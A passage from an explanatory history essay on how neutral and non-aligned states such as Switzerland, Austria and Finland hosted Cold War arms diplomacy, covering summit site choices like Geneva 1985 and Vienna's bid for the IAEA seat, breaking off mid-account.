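# Neutral and non-aligned states as conveners of Cold War arms diplomacy

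## What did neutrality mean in the Cold War, and what does a host state do?

The Cold War was the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union that ran from the late 1940s to about 1990. The United States led NATO, the Western military alliance formed in 1949, and the Soviet Union led the Warsaw Pact, its Eastern counterpart formed in 1955. From the mid-1950s the two sides negotiated, on and off, over limits on their nuclear weapons, the armies that faced each other in Central Europe, and a ban on nuclear tests. Much of this bargaining took place in Geneva, Vienna and Helsinki, in countries that belonged to neither alliance. Sometimes these countries' governments did little more than provide a venue and security. At other times their diplomats drafted text that both blocs signed, and their scientists worked on how to verify a test ban.

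People called these countries "neutral", but the word covered several different positions, and the differences affected what each of them could offer.

### Neutrality in law, as a permanent status and as a policy

In law, neutrality is the status of a state that takes no part in a war. The main rules for land war are in the Hague *Convention (V) respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers and Persons* (1907), whose text the International Committee of the Red Cross publishes. A neutral state's territory is inviolable. The warring states may not move troops or munitions across it, and the neutral state must not let them. Using force to keep them out does not count as a hostile act. A neutral government need not stop arms exports to one of the warring sides, but any restriction it imposes must apply equally to both. The treaty has no rules on joining alliances in peacetime or hosting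 conferences. Because the United States and the Soviet Union never went to war with each other, its rules never applied between them.

A permanently neutral state declares in advance that it will stay out of all wars between other states. Le News' *Swiss neutrality 5 things you ought to know* (2022) contrasts Switzerland with a state that declares itself neutral in one particular conflict, which remains free to fight in the next. Permanent neutrality also binds a state in peacetime, because it cannot join an alliance that would oblige it to fight. In *Austria's Permanent Neutrality*, Tichy, the legal adviser to Austria's foreign ministry, lists provisions in the country's criminal code and in its laws on war materials and foreign trade that exist for this reason. Tichy also argues that Austria took on permanent neutrality as a sovereign state and may end it by its own decision.

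A state's neutrality policy is everything it does beyond its legal duties to persuade others that it would keep those duties. The Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA) describes the purpose of this policy as credibility. Governments have wide discretion over it, and Austria and Switzerland used that discretion differently. Austria promised in 1955 to follow the Swiss model but joined the United Nations that December, while Switzerland stayed out until 2002. Austria also pursued what Tichy calls active neutrality, offering itself as a meeting place between East and West, a mediator and a seat for international organisations. No rule of neutrality required any of this, so a state could be fully neutral without hosting.

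Non-alignment is a political position with no body of law behind it. A non-aligned state refuses to join either Cold War bloc but does not promise to stay out of wars, and India, a leading non-aligned state, fought several. For many of these governments, according to *Neutrality and Neutralism in the Global Cold War*, avoiding military or economic dependency mattered more than the Cold War itself. They also campaigned as a movement against apartheid in South Africa and for the independence of Namibia, as the International Institute for Peace's *Friends with Enemies* (2020) recounts. A host that is outspoken on such matters may still be acceptable to both superpowers, but it does not base its case for hosting on impartiality as Switzerland does.

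### Where each state's status came from

Austria, Finland, Sweden and Switzerland were the four European neutrals that mattered most to arms diplomacy. Yugoslavia was the most prominent non-aligned state in Europe. These five states became neutral or non-aligned in very different ways.

Switzerland's neutral status is the oldest. Russia, Britain, Prussia, Austria and France accepted its neutrality at the Congress of Vienna in March 1815. In Paris that November, they recognised this neutrality as perpetual and guaranteed Switzerland's territory. The federal constitution has required the government and parliament to safeguard neutrality since 1848, but the Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (FDFA) points out that it treats neutrality as a means, not as one of the country's purposes.

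Austria's neutrality was one of the conditions for getting foreign troops out. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France had occupied the country since 1945. In the Moscow Memorandum of 15 April 1955, an Austrian delegation promised the Soviet government that Austria would become neutral. The four powers signed the State Treaty, which restored Austrian independence, on 15 May. Parliament passed the neutrality law on 26 October, the first day without foreign troops. The law, reproduced in full in International Constitutional Law's *Constitutional Law on the Neutrality of Austria* (1955), has only two short articles. In it Austria declares its permanent neutrality "of her own free will" and rules out military alliances and foreign bases for good. The State Treaty itself imposes no duty of neutrality. Tichy calls neutrality a political precondition of the treaty, not a legal requirement,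 which is why he can insist that Austria is the first interpreter of its own status.

Finland had fought the Soviet Union alongside Germany and lost. In February 1948 Stalin proposed a security pact modelled on the one he had just concluded with Hungary. The Finns refused a military alliance, and the two sides settled on a looser agreement (Kansikas 2017, *Dismantling the Soviet Security System*). Under the treaty of 6 April 1948, Finland had to fight off any attack by Germany or a German ally on Finland, or on the Soviet Union through Finnish territory. Soviet troops would help only if both governments agreed, and each side promised to join no alliance against the other.

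Finnish governments based their claim to neutrality on the preamble to their treaty with the Soviet Union, which mentioned Finland's desire to remain outside the conflicts of the great powers. In *Treaty of Friendship, Cooperation and Mutual Assistance*, Korhonen (1973), a Finnish foreign ministry official, called the treaty "fully compatible" with neutrality, which was his government's position. Western governments had doubts about how independent Finland was, and Soviet leaders wavered over whether to call it neutral. The Soviet Union fully recognized Finland's neutrality only in 1989, according to Möttölä (2021) in *From Aspiration to Consummation and Transition*.

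Sweden's neutrality rested on neither a treaty nor a constitutional clause. In 1948 and 1949 it negotiated with Norway and Denmark over a Scandinavian defence union, but in January 1949 the United States indicated that only members of the future Atlantic alliance would qualify for American military support. The plan collapsed on 30 January, according to CVCE's *Pläne für eine skandinavische Verteidigungsunion*. Norway and Denmark joined NATO, while Sweden kept the policy it had tried to follow through two world wars. E-International Relations quotes its formula as "non-alignment in peace aiming at neutrality in war". By this wording Sweden was neutral only if war came, but it belongs with the neutrals because its aim was to stay out of other states' wars.

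Yugoslavia was a communist state whose leader, Josip Broz Tito, refused to take direction from Moscow. In June 1948 Stalin had the country expelled from the Cominform, the organisation of ruling and allied communist parties. Tito then accepted Western aid and, after Stalin's death, mended relations with the Soviet Union, but he joined neither NATO nor the Warsaw Pact. In 1961 he hosted the first summit of the non-aligned states in Belgrade.

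### Why go to a third country at all?

The United States and the Soviet Union kept embassies in each other's capitals throughout the Cold War, so an ambassador could deliver a proposal in an afternoon. It is not obvious why dozens of officials spent months in Helsinki or Vienna instead.

Much of the explanation is probably practical. A delegation working in the rival's capital depends on the rival for its visas and telephone lines, and must assume that the rival's security service is listening. The home delegation can consult its leaders in person while the visitors wait for a cable. The side that travels can also look like the side that is asking. Alternating between the two capitals would even out these advantages over time, but each round would still favour one side, and a delegation that walked out in Moscow or Washington would insult its host as well as break off the negotiation. In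 a third city both delegations are guests, and they can talk informally for weeks without the attention that a Soviet general would attract in Washington. When other countries take part, as they did in the talks on European security, neither superpower's capital is a natural place to meet.

Arms diplomacy did not always require a neutral host. President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the first strategic arms agreements in Moscow in 1972, after negotiators had spent two and a half years on them in Helsinki and Vienna. Leaders could meet in a rival's capital for a ceremony or for a decision that only they could make. Neutral cities were most useful for the long negotiations beforehand.

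Neutral states also hosted talks for their own security, because a small country on the line between two armed blocs is safer if both have something to lose there. hdgö's *Vienna International Centre*, from Austria's museum of contemporary history, describes the effort to make Vienna a diplomatic hub as "a good insurance policy" for a small neutral country. The International Institute for Peace credits the European neutrals with acting as barriers between the blocs, bridges for dialogue and sources of new ideas. Its conclusions come from a conference commemorating 65 years of Austrian neutrality, so they are probably generous. But the institute cautions that neutrality alone was not enough, and that the states that succeeded with it were stable and domestically cohesive.

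### What a host state can do

"Hosting" can mean at least five kinds of help. A state may offer one kind without the rest, and some kinds give it far more influence than others.

The simplest role for a host state is to provide a meeting place. The host finds the buildings, guards them, lets the delegates in and keeps journalists at a distance. It need not take part in the talks, and it may learn the outcome when everyone else does.

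Issuing the invitation is a more political act, because the state that sends it proposes a guest list and a date. This was delicate in Europe before the early 1970s, since most Western governments did not recognise East Germany as a state. An invitation from Moscow or Washington would have looked like an attempt to gain an advantage over the other side. Governments could respond more easily to the same invitation from a small neutral country.

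A third state may also draft compromises. Negotiators often know roughly where a deal lies but cannot propose it, because doing so would mean giving up their original position. A diplomat from outside both alliances can propose the same text without conceding anything. This was the main work of the neutral and non-aligned caucus in the European security talks, and it required being a participant, which a host state is not automatically.

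Supplying technical knowledge depends much less on geography, because a country can do it wherever the talks are held. For example, to check a ban on underground nuclear tests, experts must tell explosions from earthquakes by their seismic waves. A country with good seismologists and no nuclear weapons can contribute measurements and methods, so that neither side has to rely on its opponent's.

Finally, a state that houses a permanent body commits itself for decades. The host signs a headquarters agreement, a treaty that grants the organisation premises, immunities and free access for delegates, even those from governments the host dislikes. Vienna took in the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957 and the United Nations Industrial Development Organization in 1967, and opened a large complex for them in 1979. In 1982, according to hdgö, more than 1.3 million people signed a petition against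 a new conference centre next door, but the government built it anyway.

Diplomats have an older way of classifying these contributions, as good offices or mediation, depending on whether the third party addresses the substance of the dispute. A third party providing good offices brings the parties together by offering a room, encouraging them to resume talks or carrying messages, but proposes no terms. A mediator takes part in the negotiation and makes proposals. The chapter *Mediation*, in the textbook *International Dispute Settlement* (2005), adds that a mediator is expected to make proposals, and to interpret each party's position to the other as well as transmit it. Providing a place and, usually, sending an invitation are therefore good offices, while drafting compromises is mediation. Providing technical knowledge can be either, depending on whether the experts report what their instruments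 show or recommend what the parties should agree to.

Austria's own road to independence offers an example. In June 1953, two years before the State Treaty, the Austrian foreign minister, Karl Gruber, went to see the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, at Bürgenstock, a Swiss mountain resort. According to an American diplomat's cable from that month, quoted in ThePrint's *Austrian chancellor recalls Nehru's legacy* (2024), Gruber hoped the Indians would sound out the Soviet government on its real intentions. He also told them that the most Austria could offer was a carefully worded declaration by parliament against military alliances, and only if Moscow would not sign the treaty without it.

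India provided good offices when it put Gruber's question to Moscow and brought back the answer. Nehru would have been mediating if he had written his own neutrality formula and urged both governments to accept it.

The textbook chapter concedes that it can be hard to say when good offices ended and mediation began. An envoy who reports that one side "might accept" a certain wording has already begun to shape the terms. ThePrint itself calls Nehru a mediator. It is also uncertain how much difference he made. The Austrian chancellor Karl Nehammer credited India with helping to bring the talks to a good end, but he did so in 2024, at an appearance with the visiting Indian prime minister. Stalin had died three months before the Bürgenstock meeting, and the change of leadership in Moscow probably mattered more.

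### Main events, 1955–1990

| Date | Place | Event |
|---|---|---|
| May 1955 | Vienna | The four occupying powers and Austria sign the State Treaty |
| July 1955 | Geneva | American, Soviet, British and French leaders hold a summit |
| October 1955 | Vienna | Austria's parliament passes the neutrality law |
| 1957 | Vienna | The International Atomic Energy Agency begins work |
| July–August 1958 | Geneva | Experts from East and West discuss how to detect nuclear tests |
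| June 1961 | Vienna | John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev meet |
| March 1962 | Geneva | A disarmament committee opens with eight members from outside the alliances |
| November 1969 | Helsinki | The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) open |
| May 1972 | Moscow | Nixon and Brezhnev sign the SALT I agreements |
| November 1972 | Helsinki | Preparatory talks begin for the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe (CSCE) |
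| October 1973 | Vienna | Talks open on Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions (MBFR) |
| 1 August 1975 | Helsinki | Thirty-five states sign the CSCE Final Act |
| 1977–78 | Belgrade | First CSCE follow-up meeting |
| June 1979 | Vienna | Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev sign the SALT II treaty |
| 1980–83 | Madrid | Second CSCE follow-up meeting |
| 1984–86 | Stockholm | CSCE states negotiate confidence-building measures |
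| November 1985 | Geneva | Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev meet |
| 1986–89 | Vienna | Third CSCE follow-up meeting |
| February 1989 | Vienna | The MBFR talks end |
| November 1990 | Paris | NATO and Warsaw Pact states sign a treaty on conventional forces |

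## How did the superpowers choose where their leaders met, and why Geneva in 1985?

Leaders met for a few days, not the months that negotiators did, so they had less practical need for a third country. The symbolism of the journey mattered more, because the world's press covered a president's trip to Moscow or a Soviet leader's trip to Washington.

Diplomats call these meetings summits, although the encyclopedia article *Summit Conferences* says the term has no fully satisfactory definition. It quotes a standard reference work that treats the Geneva conference of July 1955 as the first. Two State Department publications, *United States-Soviet Summits in Historical Perspective* (1983) and the document collection *United States-Soviet Summit Meetings, 1955-1979* (1985), also start with that conference. The table below lists every occasion from 1955 to 1989 on which a serving American president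 met the Soviet party leader or prime minister. For most of them, the last column gives what brought the leaders there.

| Date | Place | Leaders | Status of the host | How the place came about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1955 | Geneva | Eisenhower, Bulganin and Khrushchev, with the British and French leaders | Neutral | The four powers met in the palace built for the League of Nations |
| September 1959 | Washington and Camp David | Eisenhower, Khrushchev | American soil | Khrushchev toured the United States at Eisenhower's invitation |
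| May 1960 | Paris | Eisenhower, Khrushchev, with the British and French leaders | Allied (NATO) | France, one of the four powers, was the host |
| June 1961 | Vienna | Kennedy, Khrushchev | Neutral | Khrushchev preferred Vienna to Stockholm |
| June 1967 | Glassboro, New Jersey | Johnson, Kosygin | American soil | The town lies between New York, where Kosygin was attending the United Nations, and Washington |
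| May 1972 | Moscow | Nixon, Brezhnev | Soviet soil | Nixon accepted a Soviet invitation |
| June 1973 | Washington | Nixon, Brezhnev | American soil | Brezhnev returned Nixon's visit |
| June–July 1974 | Moscow | Nixon, Brezhnev | Soviet soil | Nixon returned Brezhnev's visit |
| November 1974 | Vladivostok | Ford, Brezhnev | Soviet soil | Ford was already travelling in East Asia |
| July–August 1975 | Helsinki | Ford, Brezhnev | Neutral | Both had come to sign the CSCE Final Act |
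| June 1979 | Vienna | Carter, Brezhnev | Neutral | Brezhnev was too ill to fly to Washington |
| November 1985 | Geneva | Reagan, Gorbachev | Neutral | Neither side would go to the other's capital first |
| October 1986 | Reykjavik | Reagan, Gorbachev | Allied (NATO) | Gorbachev wanted a quick meeting before he would visit Washington |
| December 1987 | Washington | Reagan, Gorbachev | American soil | Gorbachev made the visit he had promised in Geneva |
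| May–June 1988 | Moscow | Reagan, Gorbachev | Soviet soil | Reagan returned Gorbachev's visit |
| December 1988 | New York | Reagan, Gorbachev, with President-elect Bush | American soil | Gorbachev had come to address the United Nations |
| December 1989 | Malta | Bush, Gorbachev | Non-aligned | Gorbachev was coming from Italy, and Bush wanted an informal meeting on board ship |

### Was neutral ground for first meetings and bad times?

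Six of the seventeen meetings took place in neutral or non-aligned countries. Nine took place on superpower soil, five in the United States and four in the Soviet Union. The other two were in Paris and Reykjavik, both in NATO states. None took place in the countries of Moscow's Warsaw Pact allies.

The superpowers tended to choose neutral or non-aligned ground for the first meeting between a sitting president and a particular Soviet leader. Five of the eight first meetings were held on such ground, compared with only one of the nine later meetings. That one was in Helsinki, where Ford and Brezhnev had to be anyway. Two of the three exceptions among the first meetings have simple explanations, since Kosygin was already in New York in 1967 and Ford was already in Asia in 1974. The third is harder to explain by convenience, because Nixon went straight to Moscow in 1972, with an arms agreement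 almost ready to sign.

The evidence that the superpowers chose neutral sites when relations were bad is much weaker. Kennedy and Khrushchev met in Vienna during a crisis over Berlin, and Reagan and Gorbachev met in Geneva after more than six years without a summit. But the Helsinki meeting came when détente, the easing of tension in the 1970s, was still official policy on both sides, and Bush and Gorbachev met off Malta a few weeks after the Berlin Wall opened. In the worst periods, the leaders usually did not meet. The Christian Science Monitor's *Summits Shift From Balancing Terror to Managing Detente* describes summits as "few and far between" when tension rose. None took place between June 1961 and June 1967, or between June 1979 and November 1985.

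The leaders tended to visit each other's countries when relations were good. Seven of the nine visits fell in two short periods, 1972–74 and 1987–88. The exceptions were Khrushchev's 1959 visit to the United States, when his demand that Western troops leave Berlin was still unresolved, and Kosygin's meeting with Johnson at Glassboro, just after a war in the Middle East and during the Vietnam War.

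These counts suggest only a tendency, because there are just seventeen cases and the location in several of them depended on a leader's other travel plans. They also do not explain why a first meeting would need neutral ground. The most likely reason is that a visit to the rival's capital raises expectations of results, and two leaders who have never met do not know what they can deliver.

### What the two sides weighed

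Both governments kept count of which leaders had visited the other's country. The list in Russian Life's *Moscow Summits* implies that no sitting president visited the Soviet Union between the Yalta conference of February 1945 and Nixon's trip in May 1972. Khrushchev and Kosygin both visited the United States during that time. Kosygin tried to limit the symbolism of his trip. He had come to New York for a United Nations debate and did not want to call on Johnson in Washington, and Johnson did not want to go to New York, so they met at a college president's house in a small New Jersey town. Kosygin could still say he had come to the United States for the United Nations.

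Nixon and Ford both went to the Soviet Union in 1974, so by 1979 the Americans thought Brezhnev owed them a visit. But he was 72 and visibly failing, so Carter accepted Vienna, a short flight from Moscow. The Americans still considered the visit owed when Reagan took office. Illness continued to limit Soviet leaders' travel. The State Department's *Preface* to its published documents on 1985–86 notes that Brezhnev and the next two Soviet leaders, Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko, were all ailing while in power.

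Distance mattered to the Americans too. Reagan was 74 in November 1985 and had undergone an operation that July. His planners allowed for a flight of seven hours and forty minutes and a six-hour time difference, and wanted him in Geneva three days early to recover. They considered adding a public event on the Sunday so that reporters would not write that he had come early just to rest. Meeting in a European city also let a president see his allies on the way home. *The Trip of the President to Brussels, Belgium, November 21, 1985* (Henkel, 1985) sets out plans for a stop at which Reagan would brief the NATO governments on his talks with Gorbachev.

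A summit city also needed buildings that each side already controlled. Leaders travel with interpreters, communications staff and coding equipment, and want rooms that their own security officers have checked. Both superpowers had embassies in Vienna. Geneva is not a capital, but it houses the European office of the United Nations. The Los Angeles Times' *Geneva Profits From Thriving ‘Peace Industry’* (1985) reported that 116 countries had diplomatic missions there. The American mission had a conference hall large enough for the world's press, and the Soviet mission had a villa on its grounds.

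The press was easier to control in a city used to secret talks. In January 1985 Shultz, the American secretary of state, and his Soviet counterpart, Andrei Gromyko, met in Geneva to restart arms negotiations. Reporters who normally covered the State Department told the Los Angeles Times (1985) that the news blackout was among the most effective they could remember. Security was so tight that guards at the Soviet mission turned away the municipal rubbish collectors. The host's police could not impose such a blackout without the delegations' cooperation. Soviet and American spokesmen had good reason to give it, because neither side wanted to negotiate through the press.

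### Vienna, June 1961

When Kennedy and Khrushchev met in Vienna on 3 and 4 June 1961, they spent the first day at the American ambassador's residence and the second at the Soviet embassy, so each side hosted once. Carter and Brezhnev followed this pattern in Vienna in 1979, and signed the SALT II treaty on neutral ground in the Hofburg, the former imperial palace.

Six years after the State Treaty, Austria's government wanted the 1961 summit in Vienna as evidence that both superpowers accepted the country's neutrality and found it useful. President Adolf Schärf gave the leaders a state dinner at Schönbrunn Palace, and Austria had two days of the world's attention, but it had no part in the talks. Khrushchev renewed his threat to sign a separate peace treaty with East Germany, which would have put Western access to Berlin in doubt. He and Kennedy agreed on little except that Laos should be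 neutral. The East German government began building the Berlin Wall that August, and there is little reason to think that holding the summit in a different city would have prevented this.

### Bargaining over the place in 1985

In the spring of 1985 the Americans wanted the next summit in Washington, and Reagan had invited Mikhail Gorbachev, who had become Soviet leader in March. Shultz reported in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Shultz to President Reagan* that on 18 April he had reminded the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the invitation still stood. On 13 May the national security adviser, McFarlane, told Reagan in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (McFarlane)* that Soviet officials had asked informally about meeting in a third country or Moscow, and that the Americans had replied that they preferred the United States. McFarlane did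 not want Shultz to raise the subject with Gromyko in Vienna that week, because it would make the president seem overly anxious for a meeting. Reagan agreed, writing back that the Americans must not look as if they were "begging for a meeting" and adding, "It's our turn."

Shultz and Gromyko were in Vienna for the thirtieth anniversary of the Austrian State Treaty. Gromyko asked Shultz for a private word, and both accounts of their conversation come from Shultz. According to the State Department's *Talking Points for Secretary of State Shultz*, prepared for his report to Reagan a day or two later, Shultz urged Gromyko to consider Washington. Gromyko told him to put it out of his mind, suggested finding a European city and also mentioned Moscow. Shultz answered that the president could not go to Moscow until Gorbachev had been to Washington.

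Shultz's memoir, published years later and quoted by the editors in a note, is livelier and more specific. In it, Gromyko said Gorbachev would not come to New York for the opening of the United Nations General Assembly in September, and that November would be better. Shultz said it was the Soviet leader's turn to come to Washington, since the latest summits had been in Moscow, Vladivostok, Helsinki and Vienna. Gromyko exclaimed that this was out of the question and that the meeting should be "in Europe, in a third country". When Shultz asked whether he meant Geneva, Gromyko growled that in that case he would have to say Helsinki.

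The accounts agree that each man refused the other's capital and that Gromyko wanted a third country in Europe. They seem to differ over the day, and only the memoir names Geneva and Helsinki. The exchange about the two cities is still believable. Gromyko had no obvious objection to Geneva, where he had negotiated with Shultz four months earlier, but if Shultz named a city first, accepting it immediately would have conceded a small point to the Americans.

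New York had looked like a natural compromise, because Gorbachev could have met Reagan there without making an official visit to the United States, much as Kosygin had done. But the Americans did not want it either. In late May the White House spokesman told reporters that the American position had not changed and the meeting should be in Washington. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that some officials would rather not hold a summit at the United Nations. They gave no reason in that report, but a likely one is that Gorbachev would have had a platform before the General Assembly and Reagan would have been one of dozens of leaders there instead of the host.

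Reagan was in no hurry. According to the memoir, when Shultz reported to him on 17 May, the president wanted to "play hard to get" and was unsure about November. Shultz told him that many people in his own administration did not want a summit and that he would have to decide. Six weeks later Reagan had given up on holding the first meeting in Washington, and on 1 July Dobrynin brought Shultz a written answer. In it, as quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Gorbachev was "agreeable" to meeting in Geneva and proposed 19 and 20 November. The word suggests that he was accepting an American proposal, but it does not establish who formally proposed Geneva. Shultz announced the meeting on 3 July. News of the agreement came out together with news that Eduard Shevardnadze would replace Gromyko as foreign minister, according to a report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive.

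Geneva was neither side's first choice. The Americans had wanted Washington, and the Soviets had offered Moscow. The Americans could take some satisfaction in having suggested Geneva in May, and the Soviets in the fact that Gorbachev had not gone to Washington. The Swiss government had no visible part in these exchanges and became involved once the superpowers had chosen Geneva.

### The villa and the Soviet mission

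An American team of eight went to Geneva from 19 to 22 July to look at buildings. Rozanne Ridgway, the assistant secretary of state for European affairs, summarised their findings for Shultz in a memorandum now in the Reagan Library's *Matlock Chron July 1985 (8)*. The Americans wanted a setting where two strangers could get to know each other. They found the meeting rooms in their own mission "sterile". In the Soviet mission, a large portrait of Lenin hung over the couch where the leaders would sit for photographs.

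The Swiss government showed the team three chateaux instead. All had parkland, lake views and elegant rooms with fireplaces, which would suit a grey week in November. Ridgway saw the small rooms as an advantage because they would keep the delegations small. The Swiss were ready to provide one chateau as a neutral site where both leaders would come for every session, which would avoid what she called a "struggle over which mission is first".

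Ridgway then advised Shultz to tell Shevardnadze that the neutral site was a Swiss proposal, which she thought would give it the best chance. The Soviets could accept a suggestion from the host more easily than one from the Americans, and the Swiss also planned to recommend a neutral site to them directly. The description was accurate, since the Swiss had offered the chateaux, but it left out that the Americans wanted one for their own reasons.

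Shultz followed the advice on 31 July in Helsinki, where he and Shevardnadze were attending the tenth anniversary of the Final Act. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he told Shevardnadze that the Swiss had suggested a chateau and were concerned about "absolute security". The Swiss wanted a building set back from the road, in a thinly populated area, where they could let the press in and out. He added only afterwards that the Americans also liked the idea, because the leaders could talk in a relaxed way and take a walk.

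Shevardnadze, who had been foreign minister for less than a month, said he was not quite ready to discuss practical arrangements. But he reminded Shultz of the tradition, "today we host, then you host", and said he knew of only one exception, Tehran in 1943, where Roosevelt had stayed in the Soviet compound. He added that the matter would not be hard to resolve.

The Soviets did insist on the tradition, so the two sides used the fallback that Ridgway had allowed for in July. By August, diplomats had agreed on a preliminary format with nine hours of formal talks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets OK Format for Fall Summit*. The detailed American draft of 19 September, in the Reagan Library's *To Geneva (11/16/1985-11/21/1985) File 1 (8)*, split the hosting evenly each day. On Tuesday, Reagan would host the talks at Fleur d'Eau, a villa by the lake, and the Gorbachevs would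 give a dinner at the Soviet mission. On Wednesday, Gorbachev would host the talks at the mission, and the Reagans would give a dinner at the Maison de Saussure, where they were staying.

The building probably had some effect on the first day. The September draft lists a "Possible walk" after Tuesday afternoon's session, and that day Reagan and Gorbachev walked down to a pool house by the lake and talked in front of a fire, with only their interpreters. A talk of this kind would have been harder to arrange under the portrait of Lenin. The American arms negotiator Edward Rowny, in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Edward L. Rowny*, called Geneva a "get-to-know-you meeting" and remembered it for the fireside chat. Still, it would be too much to credit the villa with the better relations that followed, because the two men had been writing to each other since March and Gorbachev had his own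 reasons for wanting to slow the arms race.

### What Switzerland controlled

Ronald Flack, the deputy head of the American mission in Geneva, described the preparations in a 1998 interview published by ADST, an American archive of diplomats' recollections. Fifteen White House staff arrived on 1 August and began work with the Soviet mission and the Swiss. Flack found the Swiss strict, difficult and very efficient. A colleague in Washington called Switzerland "the nicest police state in the world" after dealing with the Swiss for two months.

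The Swiss guarded this control closely. At one planning meeting the American Secret Service gave the director of Geneva's airport a lapel pin so that agents could recognise him. He refused to wear it in his own airport, where everyone knew him, and demanded a good reason. An agent replied that they did not shoot people who wore one. The director complained to his government, and Flack had to handle the diplomatic incident. By his account the Soviets were secretive but caused no major problem. More of his stories are about friction among the Americans, including a bitter dispute over which of two ambassadors would greet Reagan at the foot of the aircraft steps.

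Flack was speaking thirteen years later, and some of his details probably belong to the ministers' talks in January. He repeatedly puts Gromyko at the Geneva press conference, although Gromyko was no longer foreign minister by November. The introduction to his interview places the first session in a chateau owned by the Aga Khan, whereas the American schedules list it at Fleur d'Eau. His general picture of Swiss control fits the documents from 1985, in which the Swiss set conditions on where the leaders could safely meet.

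Switzerland also benefited from hosting. Ridgway recommended that Reagan call on the Swiss president, Kurt Furgler, before the talks, which would let the Swiss treat the trip as an official visit. The September draft added national anthems and an inspection of troops. Gorbachev had to receive the same welcome, and the Los Angeles Times (1985) printed a programme in mid-November with two separate ceremonies at the same mansion on the same day. The Swiss government gave a reception for both delegations on the last evening. Govinfo's *Geneva, Switzerland*, an index to the Congressional Record, lists resolutions that members of the American Congress introduced to commend the city for hosting the summit.

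Switzerland had no influence on the substance of the summit. American and Soviet officials drafted the joint statement issued on 21 November, in which Reagan and Gorbachev agreed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and that neither side would seek military superiority. They also agreed to speed up the arms talks and supported the principle of cutting nuclear arms by half. They did not resolve their dispute over the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's missile defence programme, and the arms talks in Geneva soon stalled again.

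According to the State Department's preface, the leaders signed no formal agreements at the summit. This is true only of the leaders themselves, or of arms control, because a Soviet newsreel catalogued by Net-Film shows Shultz and Shevardnadze signing an agreement on scientific, educational and cultural exchanges. The National Security Archive (2005), a research institute in Washington, notes that the summit produced no major treaty and that observers did not see it as a breakthrough at the time.

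Switzerland provided what international law calls good offices. The only proposal it made itself was procedural, to hold all the talks in a single neutral building, and the superpowers adopted half of it. The Swiss could decide how the leaders reached the villa and how close photographers could stand, but they could not make Gorbachev hold his sessions there.

### Reykjavik, in a NATO state

At Geneva the leaders agreed to hold two more meetings, in Washington and then in Moscow, according to American Foreign Relations' *Cold War Termination Summit diplomacy geneva november 1985*. Meeting in their own capitals should have ended the need for third countries as hosts, but the next meeting took place in Iceland in October 1986.

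Thomas Simons, an American diplomat who worked on Soviet affairs, saw a summit in a third capital as a way out of a dilemma for Gorbachev. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Thomas Simons, 1986*, he explained that Gorbachev had promised without conditions to visit Washington in 1986. Back in Moscow, Gorbachev found that for political reasons he needed to know before he went what substantial result he would bring home, and the Americans offered no guarantee. He could neither make the trip safely nor withdraw his promise.

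The calendar was also awkward. The Los Angeles Times' *Shultz Confers With Dobrynin on ’86 Summit* (1986) reported that in the spring it was already too late to prepare a visit for June or July. Both countries had holidays in August, and Reagan did not want a summit in September or October because it might interfere with the congressional elections. Yet in September Gorbachev suggested a short working meeting in Iceland or London, and Reagan agreed to go to Iceland in October. He could agree because this was not supposed to be the promised visit, and Rowny recalled that it was not meant to be a summit.

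Iceland was not neutral, since it belonged to NATO and had an American air base. Gorbachev nevertheless suggested meeting either there or in London, the capital of a nuclear-armed American ally. The discussions in Iceland went further than those in Geneva had. The leaders exchanged proposals to abolish all their ballistic missiles, and failed to agree only because Gorbachev wanted to confine research on missile defence to the laboratory. In 1986 he evidently needed to meet somewhere other than Washington, but did not need the place to be neutral.

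## Why did Vienna become the seat of the International Atomic Energy Agency?

Unlike a summit city, which has to suit two leaders for a few days, the seat of an international organisation has to suit dozens of governments for decades, and the host may have to pay for the building. Austria won its first such seat, that of the IAEA, in 1956–57, soon after the last occupation troops had left.

President Eisenhower proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953. It was meant to promote the civilian uses of nuclear energy and ensure that governments did not divert them to military ends. In the spring of 1956 a working group of twelve states, including the United States, the Soviet Union and India, was still negotiating the agency's statute, and its location was undecided. The University of Vienna's *The Creation of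 the IAEA* describes the choice of Vienna as under-examined, but American documents from that spring show what the two sides in Washington wanted and why.

### The Austrian campaign

Austrian diplomats began asking UN members for support in March 1956. The State Department memorandum *Austrian Interest in Selection of Vienna as Permanent Site for IAEA* described Vienna as "far in the lead" by late May, with the backing of the Soviet bloc, many West European governments, and many Asian and African states, notably India. The Latin American governments were apparently waiting to see what the United States would do. Geneva was the only other city anyone had mentioned favourably, and the Soviet Union seemed willing to accept it too.

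The Austrian cabinet formally decided to bid on 25 April, when it authorised the foreign minister, Leopold Figl, to send an invitation once he had checked the technical requirements and found accommodation. In *Das Vienna International Centre*, a master's thesis based on Austrian archives, Lebzelter (2024) suspects that ministers had decided earlier, because Figl's submission was dated four days before the meeting. The American evidence of lobbying in March supports her. Figl argued that the agency would improve Austria's standing as a neutral state.

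Two Austrian ambassadors, Franz Matsch at the United Nations and Karl Gruber in Washington, did most of the work to bring the agency to Vienna. Gruber had asked Nehru for help in 1953 as foreign minister, but lost that post later that year after a quarrel within his party. According to Lebzelter, he hoped that winning the agency would revive his career at home. Austria also had a small technical asset in the library on atomic energy that the United States had given Vienna in September 1955, which the university's physicists looked after and enlarged.

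### The split in Washington

The Atomic Energy Commission, the American government body responsible for nuclear weapons and nuclear power, did not want the agency in Vienna. In *Agenda Planning Session*, a Commission memorandum of 30 March 1956, commissioner Willard Libby proposed that it press for New York City and take up the matter on 4 April. At a meeting probably held that month, an official named Hall recommended a seat in the United States, with Geneva as second choice. According to the Commission's minutes, the commissioners agreed and asked for a letter telling the State Department that they preferred an American seat.

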